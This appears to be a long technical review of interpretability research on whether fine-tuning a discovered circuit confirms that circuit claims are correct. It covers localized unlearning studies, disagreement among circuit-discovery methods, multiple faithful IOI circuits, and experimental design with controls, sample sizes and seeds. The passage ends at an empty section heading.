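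To find the lookup layers for sports facts, Guo and colleagues trained probes on the activations after each layer and chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in one of their three models. For more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components. Both procedures select layers by their role in an intermediate step.

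They then fine-tuned only the selected components to change or remove facts, with additional loss terms to preserve other facts and general language ability. Their controls included components selected by causal tracing or attribution patching, random components with the same number of parameters, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. In one experiment, the model had to forget which athletes play basketball. Lower percentages mean that it named the correct sport less often:

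| What they trained | Same prompt as in training | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

Training the components located by attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the training prompt, but the model could still usually identify the sport in a multiple-choice test. Training the lookup layers removed the knowledge in both formats.

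Two other tests support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they gave for selected athletes, then retrained them on the true answers for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers when causal tracing had selected the components to edit, but only about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers. Probes of the early layers also identified the original sport almost perfectly after edits with output-based methods, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers.

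Training the lookup layers convincingly outperforms methods that select by output, but its advantage over simpler baselines is less clear. Guessing among four sports would give 25% on the multiple-choice test, so training the whole model also left little usable knowledge. In the retraining test, training the whole model, all MLP layers, random components or random MLP layers worked about as well as training the lookup layers.

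Learning rates complicate the comparison too. Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended strongly on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for the lookup layers, the components chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model. They trained the random components at the rate chosen for causal tracing, which caused almost no forgetting even on the training prompt. The random components' poor result may therefore reflect weak training. Random MLP layers are a fairer control because they were trained at the lookup layers' rate. The lookup layers also did better than these on multiple-choice questions in all four editing tasks, which is the best evidence that the location mattered.

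Guo and colleagues' result gives limited support to localization. Nearly all their methods did well on the prompts used in training, so success on those prompts still didn't identify the lookup layers. The advantage of targeting those layers appeared when they tested the proposed mechanism's prediction that removing a fact at its source should make it unavailable to other kinds of question.

### Later tests of localized unlearning

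Later evidence is mixed. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on removing knowledge by changing selected parameters. They concluded that the location of the parameters doesn't by itself indicate how effective the removal will be.

All such studies face the difficulty that nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores its knowledge. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained models on invented people's personal details, divided into six groups, and used a gradient mask to confine each group to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing unlearning methods to half of the groups and checked whether the methods mainly changed the weights assigned to those groups.

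The methods did hardly better than chance at targeting the correct weights. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, Boglioni and colleagues measured how often a weight from the correct set showed more sign of targeted change than a weight from outside it. Of the three methods, the best at forgetting scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Yet judged by the model's answers, it removed the addresses nearly as well as an "oracle" method that changed only the correct weights, so a change in behaviour was again compatible with editing almost anywhere.

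The oracle did better when the researchers tried to recover the addresses by training the model further on other people's details, with fewer addresses resurfacing. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that editing the right location makes removal more durable. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted this retraining equally well. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so location may not explain all of the difference. And weights scattered at random by design may behave differently from a mechanism that a model developed by itself.

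### From editing to fine-tuning a circuit

Some of these experiments are close to circuit-targeted fine-tuning. In the Fact Amplification experiments, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers to strengthen a fact the model already knew. Tracing added only 1.0 percentage point to the explained variance when they trained one layer and 1.1 when they trained five. Wang and Veitch trained selected heads on one set of questions and tested them on another. Their finding that random heads can match the selected ones is therefore direct evidence about fine-tuning, at least for truthfulness.

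Editing a single fact is a less exact precedent for training a skill. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an edit only has to raise the probability of one fixed word when the Eiffel Tower is mentioned. To improve addition, the trained components need information about both numbers and have to produce an answer that depends on both, so fewer locations should work. Successfully editing a fact at an arbitrary layer therefore doesn't show that arbitrary components could learn arithmetic. Guo and colleagues' approach may also work unusually well for facts, if localization works mainly for knowledge stored in MLP layers.

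The scale also differs, because Hase and colleagues compared single MLP layers, or blocks of five, while a circuit claim concerns many components and the connections between them. Even if tracing is useless for choosing one layer, training a whole circuit together could still have an advantage that training any of its parts separately does not. Nur'aini and colleagues tested that possibility more directly in their fine-tuning comparisons and found no consistent advantage in accuracy.

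Longer training may also change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed localization during post-training, the training that follows pretraining. It reports that gradient-based methods are better at predicting some of the components that will be critical after the update. One would expect this if those methods favour components that learn quickly, and it makes their success weak evidence about the original mechanism.

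*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) comes closest to testing whether localization helps when fine-tuning a broader behaviour. It used human corrections of AI agents' mistakes as training data and compared training all layers with training only the layers that causal tests had identified. In a Qwen model, the localized version trained 3.3 million parameters in layers 24 to 31, instead of 15 million throughout the model. Results were mixed across five model families. The paper also proposed two rules for predicting when localized training would succeed, including one based on how deep in the model the causal effect peaked. Both rules failed when tested on new model families.

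## Is there one stable circuit for the tuning to confirm?

Researchers who speak of "the IOI circuit" assume that there is only one, that different discovery methods would find it, and that it stays in place during training. If another set of components would have passed the same tests and trained equally well, a gain from tuning the first set is no reason to prefer that set.

### Six methods on the same task

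Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had already published a circuit. They checked how many of 15 heads from that circuit were among each method's 15 highest-scoring components. They also measured faithfulness in two ways, replacing the activity outside the circuit either with values from corrupted prompts or with zeros:

| Method | Published heads in its top 15 | Faithfulness (corrupted values) | Faithfulness (zeros) |
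|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP, another variant of attribution patching, averages gradients along a path adapted to the model. It found the most published heads, but its circuit did badly when zeros replaced the rest of the model. CD-T found none of the published heads, yet its circuit did well on both faithfulness tests. The faithfulness scores alone would give a researcher no reason to reject CD-T's circuit in favour of the published one.

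The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLP layers, which the published circuit lacks because Wang and colleagues searched only for heads. The other three are heads, so CD-T's top 15 could have matched at most three components of the published circuit.

The faithfulness scores also probably apply to much larger sets than the top 15. The same sparsity setting kept 70% of the components in a Llama model. In GPT-2 small, that would be about 109 of the 156 heads and MLP layers. A set of that size could include many of the published heads even if none of them ranked near the top. The comparison therefore shows that methods disagree about which components matter most, not that two separate circuits perform IOI.

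ACDC's poor result partly reflects the setup. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size varies, and Seth and colleagues had to convert it to a fixed number of components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, got the opposite ranking when they compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88% of the time. EAP-IG's circuits managed 2% with the same number of edges, and reached 60% only with five times as many. The two methods' equally large circuits had an overlap of 0.28. (Overlap here is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, also known as Jaccard similarity or intersection over union.)

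A single method can look much more consistent. When Seth and colleagues repeated EAP-IG on three samples of prompts in each of six models, the circuits' average overlaps ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. But if each circuit keeps 70% of the components, two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. Agreement between runs of one method also can't show that the method's assumptions are right, since every run shares them.

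Whether a circuit counts as faithful can also depend on the choice of ablation. Seth and colleagues found a circuit in a Qwen model for refusing harmful requests. When they replaced values outside the circuit with corrupted ones, the circuit preserved 85% of the model's preference for refusing over complying, but when they replaced them with zeros, the model favoured complying.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

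In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for circuits that differ from one another. They started from DiscoGP, a method that gives every edge an adjustable score and trains the scores while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training rewards a small set of edges that can do the task alone and without which the rest of the model cannot do it. Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf.

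After finding one circuit, with edges $R$, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing those edges:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{size}} + \beta\, L_{\text{rest}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{reuse}}, \qquad L_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, $l_e$ is the score of edge $e$, and $\sigma$ maps that score to a number between 0 and 1. The first three terms of the loss penalize errors on the task, extra edges, and any ability left in the rest of the model. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each requirement counts.

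On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so the circuits shared about twice as many as expected by chance, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

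They found similar pairs on tests of grammar and on completing Python documentation, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0% and accuracies above 91%. Searches without the penalty also found different circuits. When 20 such searches for an IOI circuit differed only in their random starting point, the circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

Other methods were also sensitive to choices that should not matter. ACDC found different IOI circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it went through a layer's heads. When the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, the circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. EAP's circuits changed when they used different names in the prompts, although the names don't affect the task.

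Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can perform one task through several distinct mechanisms, all present during normal operation. These mechanisms would differ from the backup heads in Wang and colleagues' study, which took over only after ablation.

### How separate are the circuits?

Their results suggest that A and B are not independent mechanisms. Ablating A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 edges that belong to neither. If B were a complete second mechanism, the model should still do the task, but accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. Either the 96 edges that B shares with A are essential, or some of the other edges interfere with B once A is removed.

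Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that some shared edges are important. They kept only the edges common to more and more of their IOI circuits. Accuracy was still above 90% with 11 edges left, and 86.7% with three of those. The three edges form a single chain that runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which is why Chen and colleagues say that no component is indispensable. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, it no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. It did find good circuits when they split IOI into two tasks by the order of the names. So a circuit that handles only one order doesn't need the three edges, but a circuit that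 handles both seems to need some of them.

The 20 circuits from different starting points also have more in common than the very small number of edges shared by all 20 suggests. Together they covered 6,560 edges, whereas 20 random sets of the same size would cover about 15,000, and almost certainly no edge would be in all 20. The edges the search selected evidently came from a limited part of the model.

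How much the circuits vary depends on what they must reproduce. Chen and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, a related method, with two losses. One rewarded only the right answer, and the other required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. With the second loss, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 6.4% to 34.0% on IOI and from 10.9% to 34.4% on Python documentation, but pruning still didn't lead to a single circuit. Many circuits can rank "Mary" above "John", but fewer can also match the model's probabilities for every other token.

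### Why so many subsets can work

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that, near the model's usual activity, each edge $e$ adds a fixed amount $c_e$ to the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. A circuit $C$ then produces

$$d(C) \approx \sum_{e \in C} c_e$$

and gives the right answer whenever this sum is positive. There are more than $10^{1900}$ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500, so a great many choices will have almost the same sum. If the sum is comfortably above zero, small differences between them won't change the answer. Under assumptions of this kind, Chen and colleagues prove that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist.

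The proof explains why circuit discovery can return different subsets, but it doesn't show that the model uses each subset as a mechanism. Similarly, if ten people each put £10 into a fund and a purchase costs £50, any five of them could have paid for it, but that doesn't make each of the 252 possible groups of five a separate buyer.

A subset may also do a task differently from the intact model, as the three-edge circuit probably does. Wang and colleagues classified head 7 in layer 10 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, this head gets information only through its value input, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If this is right, the circuit gets most answers correct by roughly counting names, whereas in the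 full model the same head attends selectively.

### Different circuits, but the same computation?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether circuits with different edges perform different computations. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and both conclude that one discovered circuit doesn't uniquely identify a mechanism.

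The main task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is copying. The prompt lists five unrelated words, then a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from relatively rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The rule is always the same, so any difference between the circuits should come from the words or the discovery method. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

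| Parameters | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, even two circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. A researcher who had run ACDC only once per band might have mistaken this variation for evidence that the model uses one circuit for rare words and another for common ones.

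The last column tests whether the differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges that only one band's circuit contained. They measured the improvement on that band and the average improvement on the other conditions:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average improvement on the other conditions}}{\text{improvement on the edges' own band}}$$

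In the largest model, the added edges improved accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own word-frequency band and by 73.3 points on other bands. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. With these edges alone, the model got no answers right.

The edges present in all five conditions were not enough either, achieving 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But adding edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Researchers who want a reliable circuit could therefore run discovery several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs.

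The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with its value from another prompt, then checked whether the model produced the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used words from the same band.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable than these results suggest. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% right on more common words, but circuits for more common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges, including most of those in the circuits for more common words. When they repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, edges specific to one band again transferred well (94% to 99% efficiency), but the circuits for rare words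 were no longer consistently larger.

### Could the tests have detected different mechanisms?

A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the method can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not use of the table, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse, which shows that these six models used different components for the two rules.

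The same pipeline detected this clearly. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (a transfer efficiency of −6%). The transfer test was needed to tell same-task circuits from different-task ones, because overlap alone would have been misleading: it was only 0.385 for circuits that performed the same copying task in the largest Pythia model.

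This makes the argument for one shared copying mechanism fairly strong, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. Changing word frequency is a mild intervention, and the procedure didn't push the circuits apart the way Chen and colleagues' penalty did. Two circuits could also transfer well because the model has several routes that each work at every frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would take targeted ablations of several circuits. Their results count against fully separate routes, because removing any one circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. A complete second route should have kept the model working, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

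### If several circuits would train well

Neither paper trained the circuits it found in pretrained models, so the research doesn't show directly that all of them would improve under tuning. It seems likely, since random heads often train as well as a circuit and Seth and colleagues found no average advantage for selected components over random ones. Suppose that two circuits, A and B, are both faithful, and that someone tunes A and sees a gain. Bayes' rule for the two competing claims is

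$$\frac{P(H_A \mid \text{gain})}{P(H_B \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid H_A)}{P(\text{gain} \mid H_B)} \times \frac{P(H_A)}{P(H_B)}$$

where $H_A$ is the claim that A alone implements the task and $H_B$ the same claim about B. If tuning A would probably produce a gain even when B is the real mechanism, the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the gain leaves the odds almost unchanged.

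The problem gets worse with more candidates. If 20 circuits are equally plausible and exactly one is right, each starts with a 5% probability of being right. With the same illustrative probabilities as before (0.95 for a gain if the tuned circuit is the right one and 0.90 if it is not), a gain would raise the tuned circuit's probability from 5% to about 5.3%. If tuning the other 19 were equally successful, all 20 probabilities would return to 5%.

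Fine-tuning may not even distinguish two such circuits. A gradient mask selects components, whereas A and B are sets of *edges*. Circuit A has 1,158 edges among the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, an average of more than seven per component, and B has more. The two circuits could therefore use many of the same heads but connect them differently. Masks built from them would then train mostly the same parameters, so tuning A might in effect tune B as well.

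Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this difference in detail can affect accuracy. When they kept only the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across their models. When they also kept every other outgoing edge of the components where those edges start, it ranged from 51% to 99%. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A head-level experiment can thus succeed largely through connections outside the claimed circuit.

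The edges shared across conditions in the Pythia models contain most of a well-known copying mechanism. Some heads record which token came before, and others, called induction heads, use that record to find the token to copy. Even without a unique list of edges, researchers could be right that the models copy in this way. Tuning those heads might then provide some evidence about their role if it outperforms a suitable control, but it couldn't confirm one list over another.

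### Does fine-tuning keep the same circuit?

A circuit could also change while researchers train it. The best-known evidence that it stays the same comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). This study of entity tracking is the source of the premise that fine-tuning strengthens circuits a model already has. The model read prompts that placed objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then had to say what one box contained.

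Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit for this task in Llama-7B. Path patching is a form of activation patching that replaces the signal along one route between components. They found 90 heads and removed those that contributed little, leaving 72. The heads work in four groups that pass information from the earlier mention of the box to the end of the prompt, where the last group attends to the right object. As in the IOI study, they left all the MLP layers intact.

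They then tested the same 72 heads in three models that other training had produced from Llama-7B, without adjusting the circuit:

| Model | Further training | Full model | Only the 72 heads intact | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

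Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so the 72 heads remained important. In the two arithmetic models, they outperformed the full original Llama-7B.

But the original circuit accounts for less than half of the improvement. Arithmetic training raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the original circuit's by 7 points in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B. The rest depended on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues repeated circuit discovery in these two models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had apparently both strengthened the old circuit and added to it, which combines mechanism editing with capacity recruitment.

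Prakash and colleagues used evidence other than the gain to establish what the heads do. They changed one aspect of a prompt at a time, such as the name of an object or its position, and looked for heads that carried the corresponding information. They found that the circuit tracks the *position* of the right object in the text, and that its groups of heads have the same roles in all four models.

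The researchers introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copied an activation from the fine-tuned model into the original. If the original then does better, the copied activation contains part of the improvement. Copying activations from the entity-tracking circuit improved Llama-7B, and the results suggested that the fine-tuned model had better information about position. This is much stronger evidence about a mechanism than a higher score, because it connects the improvement to a step they had already identified in the original model.

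It is still evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which could strengthen heads anywhere in the model. A mask prevents that, but it could also limit how much a correct circuit improves. If the best solution requires about 100 more heads, as the larger circuits in the arithmetic models suggest, training only the original 72 may produce a smaller gain than expected even if the circuit claim was true.

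### When the connections change

In Wang, Hu and colleagues' study of mathematical problems, by contrast, training changed the circuits' connections much more than their components. The models' accuracy before fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Llama-7B already tracked entities with 66% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing among seven boxes, so it had a working mechanism for training to strengthen. Wang, Hu and colleagues' models usually got their problems wrong.

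The two studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues kept a set of heads and the connections between them intact. If training had rerouted information among those heads, the circuit could still have had a high faithfulness score. They also tested what each group of heads does, which provides some protection against missing such a change.

A change in edges between two stages of training doesn't necessarily mean that the computation changed. Two runs of ACDC on the same model, the largest Pythia, with the same kind of prompt had an overlap of less than 0.4. Changes during training would be evidence of rewiring only if they exceeded the variation between repeated runs at a single stage, and a transfer test would still be needed to show that the new edges do something different.

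The changes in edges can help decide where to put trainable parameters, even if it's unclear what the changes mean. Wang, Hu and colleagues' circuit-aware version of LoRA beat standard LoRA by 2.46% on average with a similar number of parameters.

### Training can make a circuit sufficient

Training can even give a set of components all the properties that circuit tests check for. In the earlier toy model, with output $(a+b)x$ and target $2x$, the first component produces all of the output at the start ($a = 1$, $b = 0$). Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that the second component is the circuit.

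Training only $b$ raises that component's faithfulness, measured by the size of the output, from 0 to 0.5. A different loss can take it all the way to 1. Let both components train, and add a term for the error that the supposed circuit makes when the first component is switched off:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - 2)^2$$

The only minimum is at $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, so training has moved the entire computation into the second component, where the researcher claimed it was. Ablating that component now destroys the output. It passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity perfectly, although it contributed nothing to the original model.

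A model might be easier to inspect or edit if its computation happens in a small, known set of components.

Learning an edge mask carries a milder form of the same risk. DiscoGP doesn't change the model's weights, but it uses training to choose among an enormous number of possible subgraphs, and it rewards the ones that can do the task alone. If the three-edge IOI circuit works by counting names, its success may result from this kind of selection.

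Good performance after training also doesn't show how the model achieves it. Seven small transformers learned Bayat Makou and colleagues' two rules, each with at least 99% accuracy on both. The models differed only in their random seed, yet an ablation test showed separate components for the two rules in only six of them.

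## What kind of tuning experiment would support a circuit claim?

A gain from tuning is weak evidence for a circuit claim because many other explanations predict it too. A better experiment rules them out one at a time by comparing the circuit with closely matched control sets, measuring more than final accuracy, and tracing the gain to particular changes in the weights. None of the studies described so far does all of this, though most of the steps have been done before.

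### Before training

The task should leave room for improvement, but the model should already succeed often enough to have a mechanism worth looking for. Full fine-tuning helps check whether there is room to improve. If training every parameter doesn't help, a lack of improvement from training only the circuit means little. Researchers can compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, instead of reading what it writes, so that it doesn't gain points just by learning the answer format. Researchers also need separate examples for finding the circuit, training it, choosing learning rates and testing the result.

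Researchers should then ablate the circuit in the original model. *RESCUE* (2026) does this with circuits for mistakes. It ablates units that seem to cause wrong answers, checks that accuracy rises on problems the model got wrong and holds steady on the others, and only then trains those units. *MechRL* (2026) adds a specificity check, which tests whether a random subgraph of the same size is just as faithful as the circuit. Passing this check is weak evidence about tuning. In *CircuitKIT*, EAP-IG's circuits beat random subgraphs in all 12 combinations of six models and two tasks, yet selected components had no advantage on average in the tuning experiment.

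Ablating the circuit only after training is not enough, because training can change which components matter. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) deliberately trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer components. In 30 of 32 cases, its circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models, by a factor of 8.1 on average at comparable accuracy. With the weights frozen, the same search did worse than EAP-IG in 29 of 32 cases, so the training produced the smaller circuits.

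### Which sets to compare

Each control deals with a different rival explanation:

| What the researchers train for comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random components outside the circuit | Almost any set of this size can learn the task |
| Other components in the same layers | These layers are good places to train |
| Components with low discovery scores | Influence on the answer before training makes no difference |
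| Another discovery method's circuit | The gain doesn't favour this list of components over others |
| Components with equally large gradients | The circuit learns quickly for reasons unrelated to its role |
| The circuit, on another task with the same answer format | The gain comes from learning how to answer |

The control sets should have the same number of parameters as the circuit and the same mix of heads and neurons. They should contain none of the circuit's components, except when the control is a circuit found by another method. In models where several heads share key and value weights, the experiment should train only the query and output weights, since changing a shared matrix could also change heads in the circuit. If two methods' circuits overlap heavily, we should expect similar gains from tuning them, so training only the parts that differ is more informative.

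Matching the gradients takes a calculation. For a set $S$, the researcher adds up the squared gradients on some training examples,

$$G(S) = \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

which determines how fast the first steps of plain gradient descent lower the loss. The researcher then draws sets from outside the circuit until one has about the same $G(S)$ and the same number of parameters. This removes the head start that a circuit gets when discovery favours components that learn quickly. The match holds only at the start, because gradients change during training.

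This control may be too strict. Components could have large gradients because they do the task, and matching on gradients would then remove part of a real difference. It is therefore best to report comparisons with both size-matched and gradient-matched sets. A circuit that beats only the size-matched sets may simply be easy to train. Beating the gradient-matched sets as well is a much harder test. Sometimes no match will exist because the circuit contains nearly all the components with large gradients. A larger control set could then match the gradients but not the parameter count.

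Each set also needs its own learning rate. The researcher can try the same list of rates for every set and keep the one that works best for that set on validation examples. Without this step, a control may do worse than the circuit only because its learning rate was too low, which probably happened to Guo and colleagues' random components.

### How many test questions?

The differences between circuits and controls are often about three percentage points or less. To compare two accuracies near $p$, the number of independent test questions per condition should be about

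$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. For a difference of three points near 68% accuracy,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.68 \times 0.32}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

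*CircuitKIT*'s tuning experiment used 300 questions. With so few, a real advantage of three points would reach significance only about 12% of the time. The advantage would have to be nearly 11 points to reach significance 80% of the time.

The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. When both models answer the same questions, as they usually do, a paired test needs fewer. The standard choice, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes, is McNemar's test. It uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right:

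$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}}$$

Here $n_{10}$ is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and $n_{01}$ is the number that only the second gets right. The share of questions that only one model gets right replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the sample-size formula. That share would be about 44% for two unrelated models with 68% accuracy, but it may be far lower for two models tuned from the same starting point. Detecting a three-point difference in accuracy takes about 1,740 questions if the share is 20%, and about 870 if it is 10%.

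Another way to reduce the number is to score each question by the probability the model gives to the right answer, which varies less than a score of 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this where possible, and arrives at 969 questions for a three-point difference in a worked example. (The assumptions in the example actually imply about 730. Two evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 have differences with a variance of 1/12, not 1/9.)

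Related questions raise the number again. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. GSM-Symbolic could be affected too, because all its problems come from 100 templates, so 2,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent problems.

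Using several controls also gives the circuit several chances to beat one by luck. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on an exam of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Whether a circuit experiment needs such a correction depends on what counts as success. If the circuit has to beat *every* control, each comparison can be tested at the 5% level, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim. If beating any one of five controls would count, a correction is necessary. Holm's method, for example, would require the smallest $p$-value to be below 0.01.

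### How many training runs?

Scores vary with the random seed as well as with the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek and differed only in the seed, which determined the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a similar spread on some language tasks. On one of them, the standard deviation over five seeds was about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2).

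Adding test questions doesn't reduce the noise from seeds. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is only 2 points, and researchers train each of two equally good sets once and test both on 3,800 questions. An analysis that ignores the seeds would report a significant difference between the two sets about half the time.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds, the number of runs per set has to be at least

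$$R = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

even with unlimited test questions. To detect three points with 80% power, that means 34 runs per set if $\sigma$ is 4.4, seven if it is 2, and two if it is 1. A pilot study would have to estimate $\sigma$, and three runs are too few for that. The 95% interval around the estimate of 4.4 runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Masked training may be less noisy than training an adapter, because it starts from the model's own weights and has no random starting values.

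Using the same seeds for the circuit and its controls can help, because both are then tuned on the same examples in the same order. An unlucky sample may hurt them equally, and the difference between their scores will vary less than either score. Each run should still use a new random control, or the result may depend on one unusually good or bad selection.

### What to measure besides accuracy

With enough data, many sets of components may reach the same final accuracy, but they could differ in how quickly they learn. If a mechanism already exists and only needs strengthening, a few examples may be enough, while components that are new to the task may need more. Researchers can train each set on, say, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples and compare the whole learning curves. A tie would be only weak evidence against the circuit, because components new to the task can learn just as fast if they receive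 the same information, as in the earlier toy model.

Testing transfer to new forms of the task is often more revealing. Suppose a model still makes mistakes on IOI, and researchers train it only on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is always the first name, so the model could learn to repeat the first name. That shortcut fails when the sentence begins "When John and Mary". If training has strengthened the S-Inhibition Heads, which suppress the repeated name wherever it appears, the gain should carry over to the new order. The controls are still necessary because training might teach the circuit's own components the shortcut.

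Retention of other abilities after tuning is useful evidence only if the researchers say in advance which abilities should survive and why. For example, they might ablate the circuit in the original model to find which abilities depend on it, then predict that tuning will change those abilities more than the others.

### Where did the gain come from?

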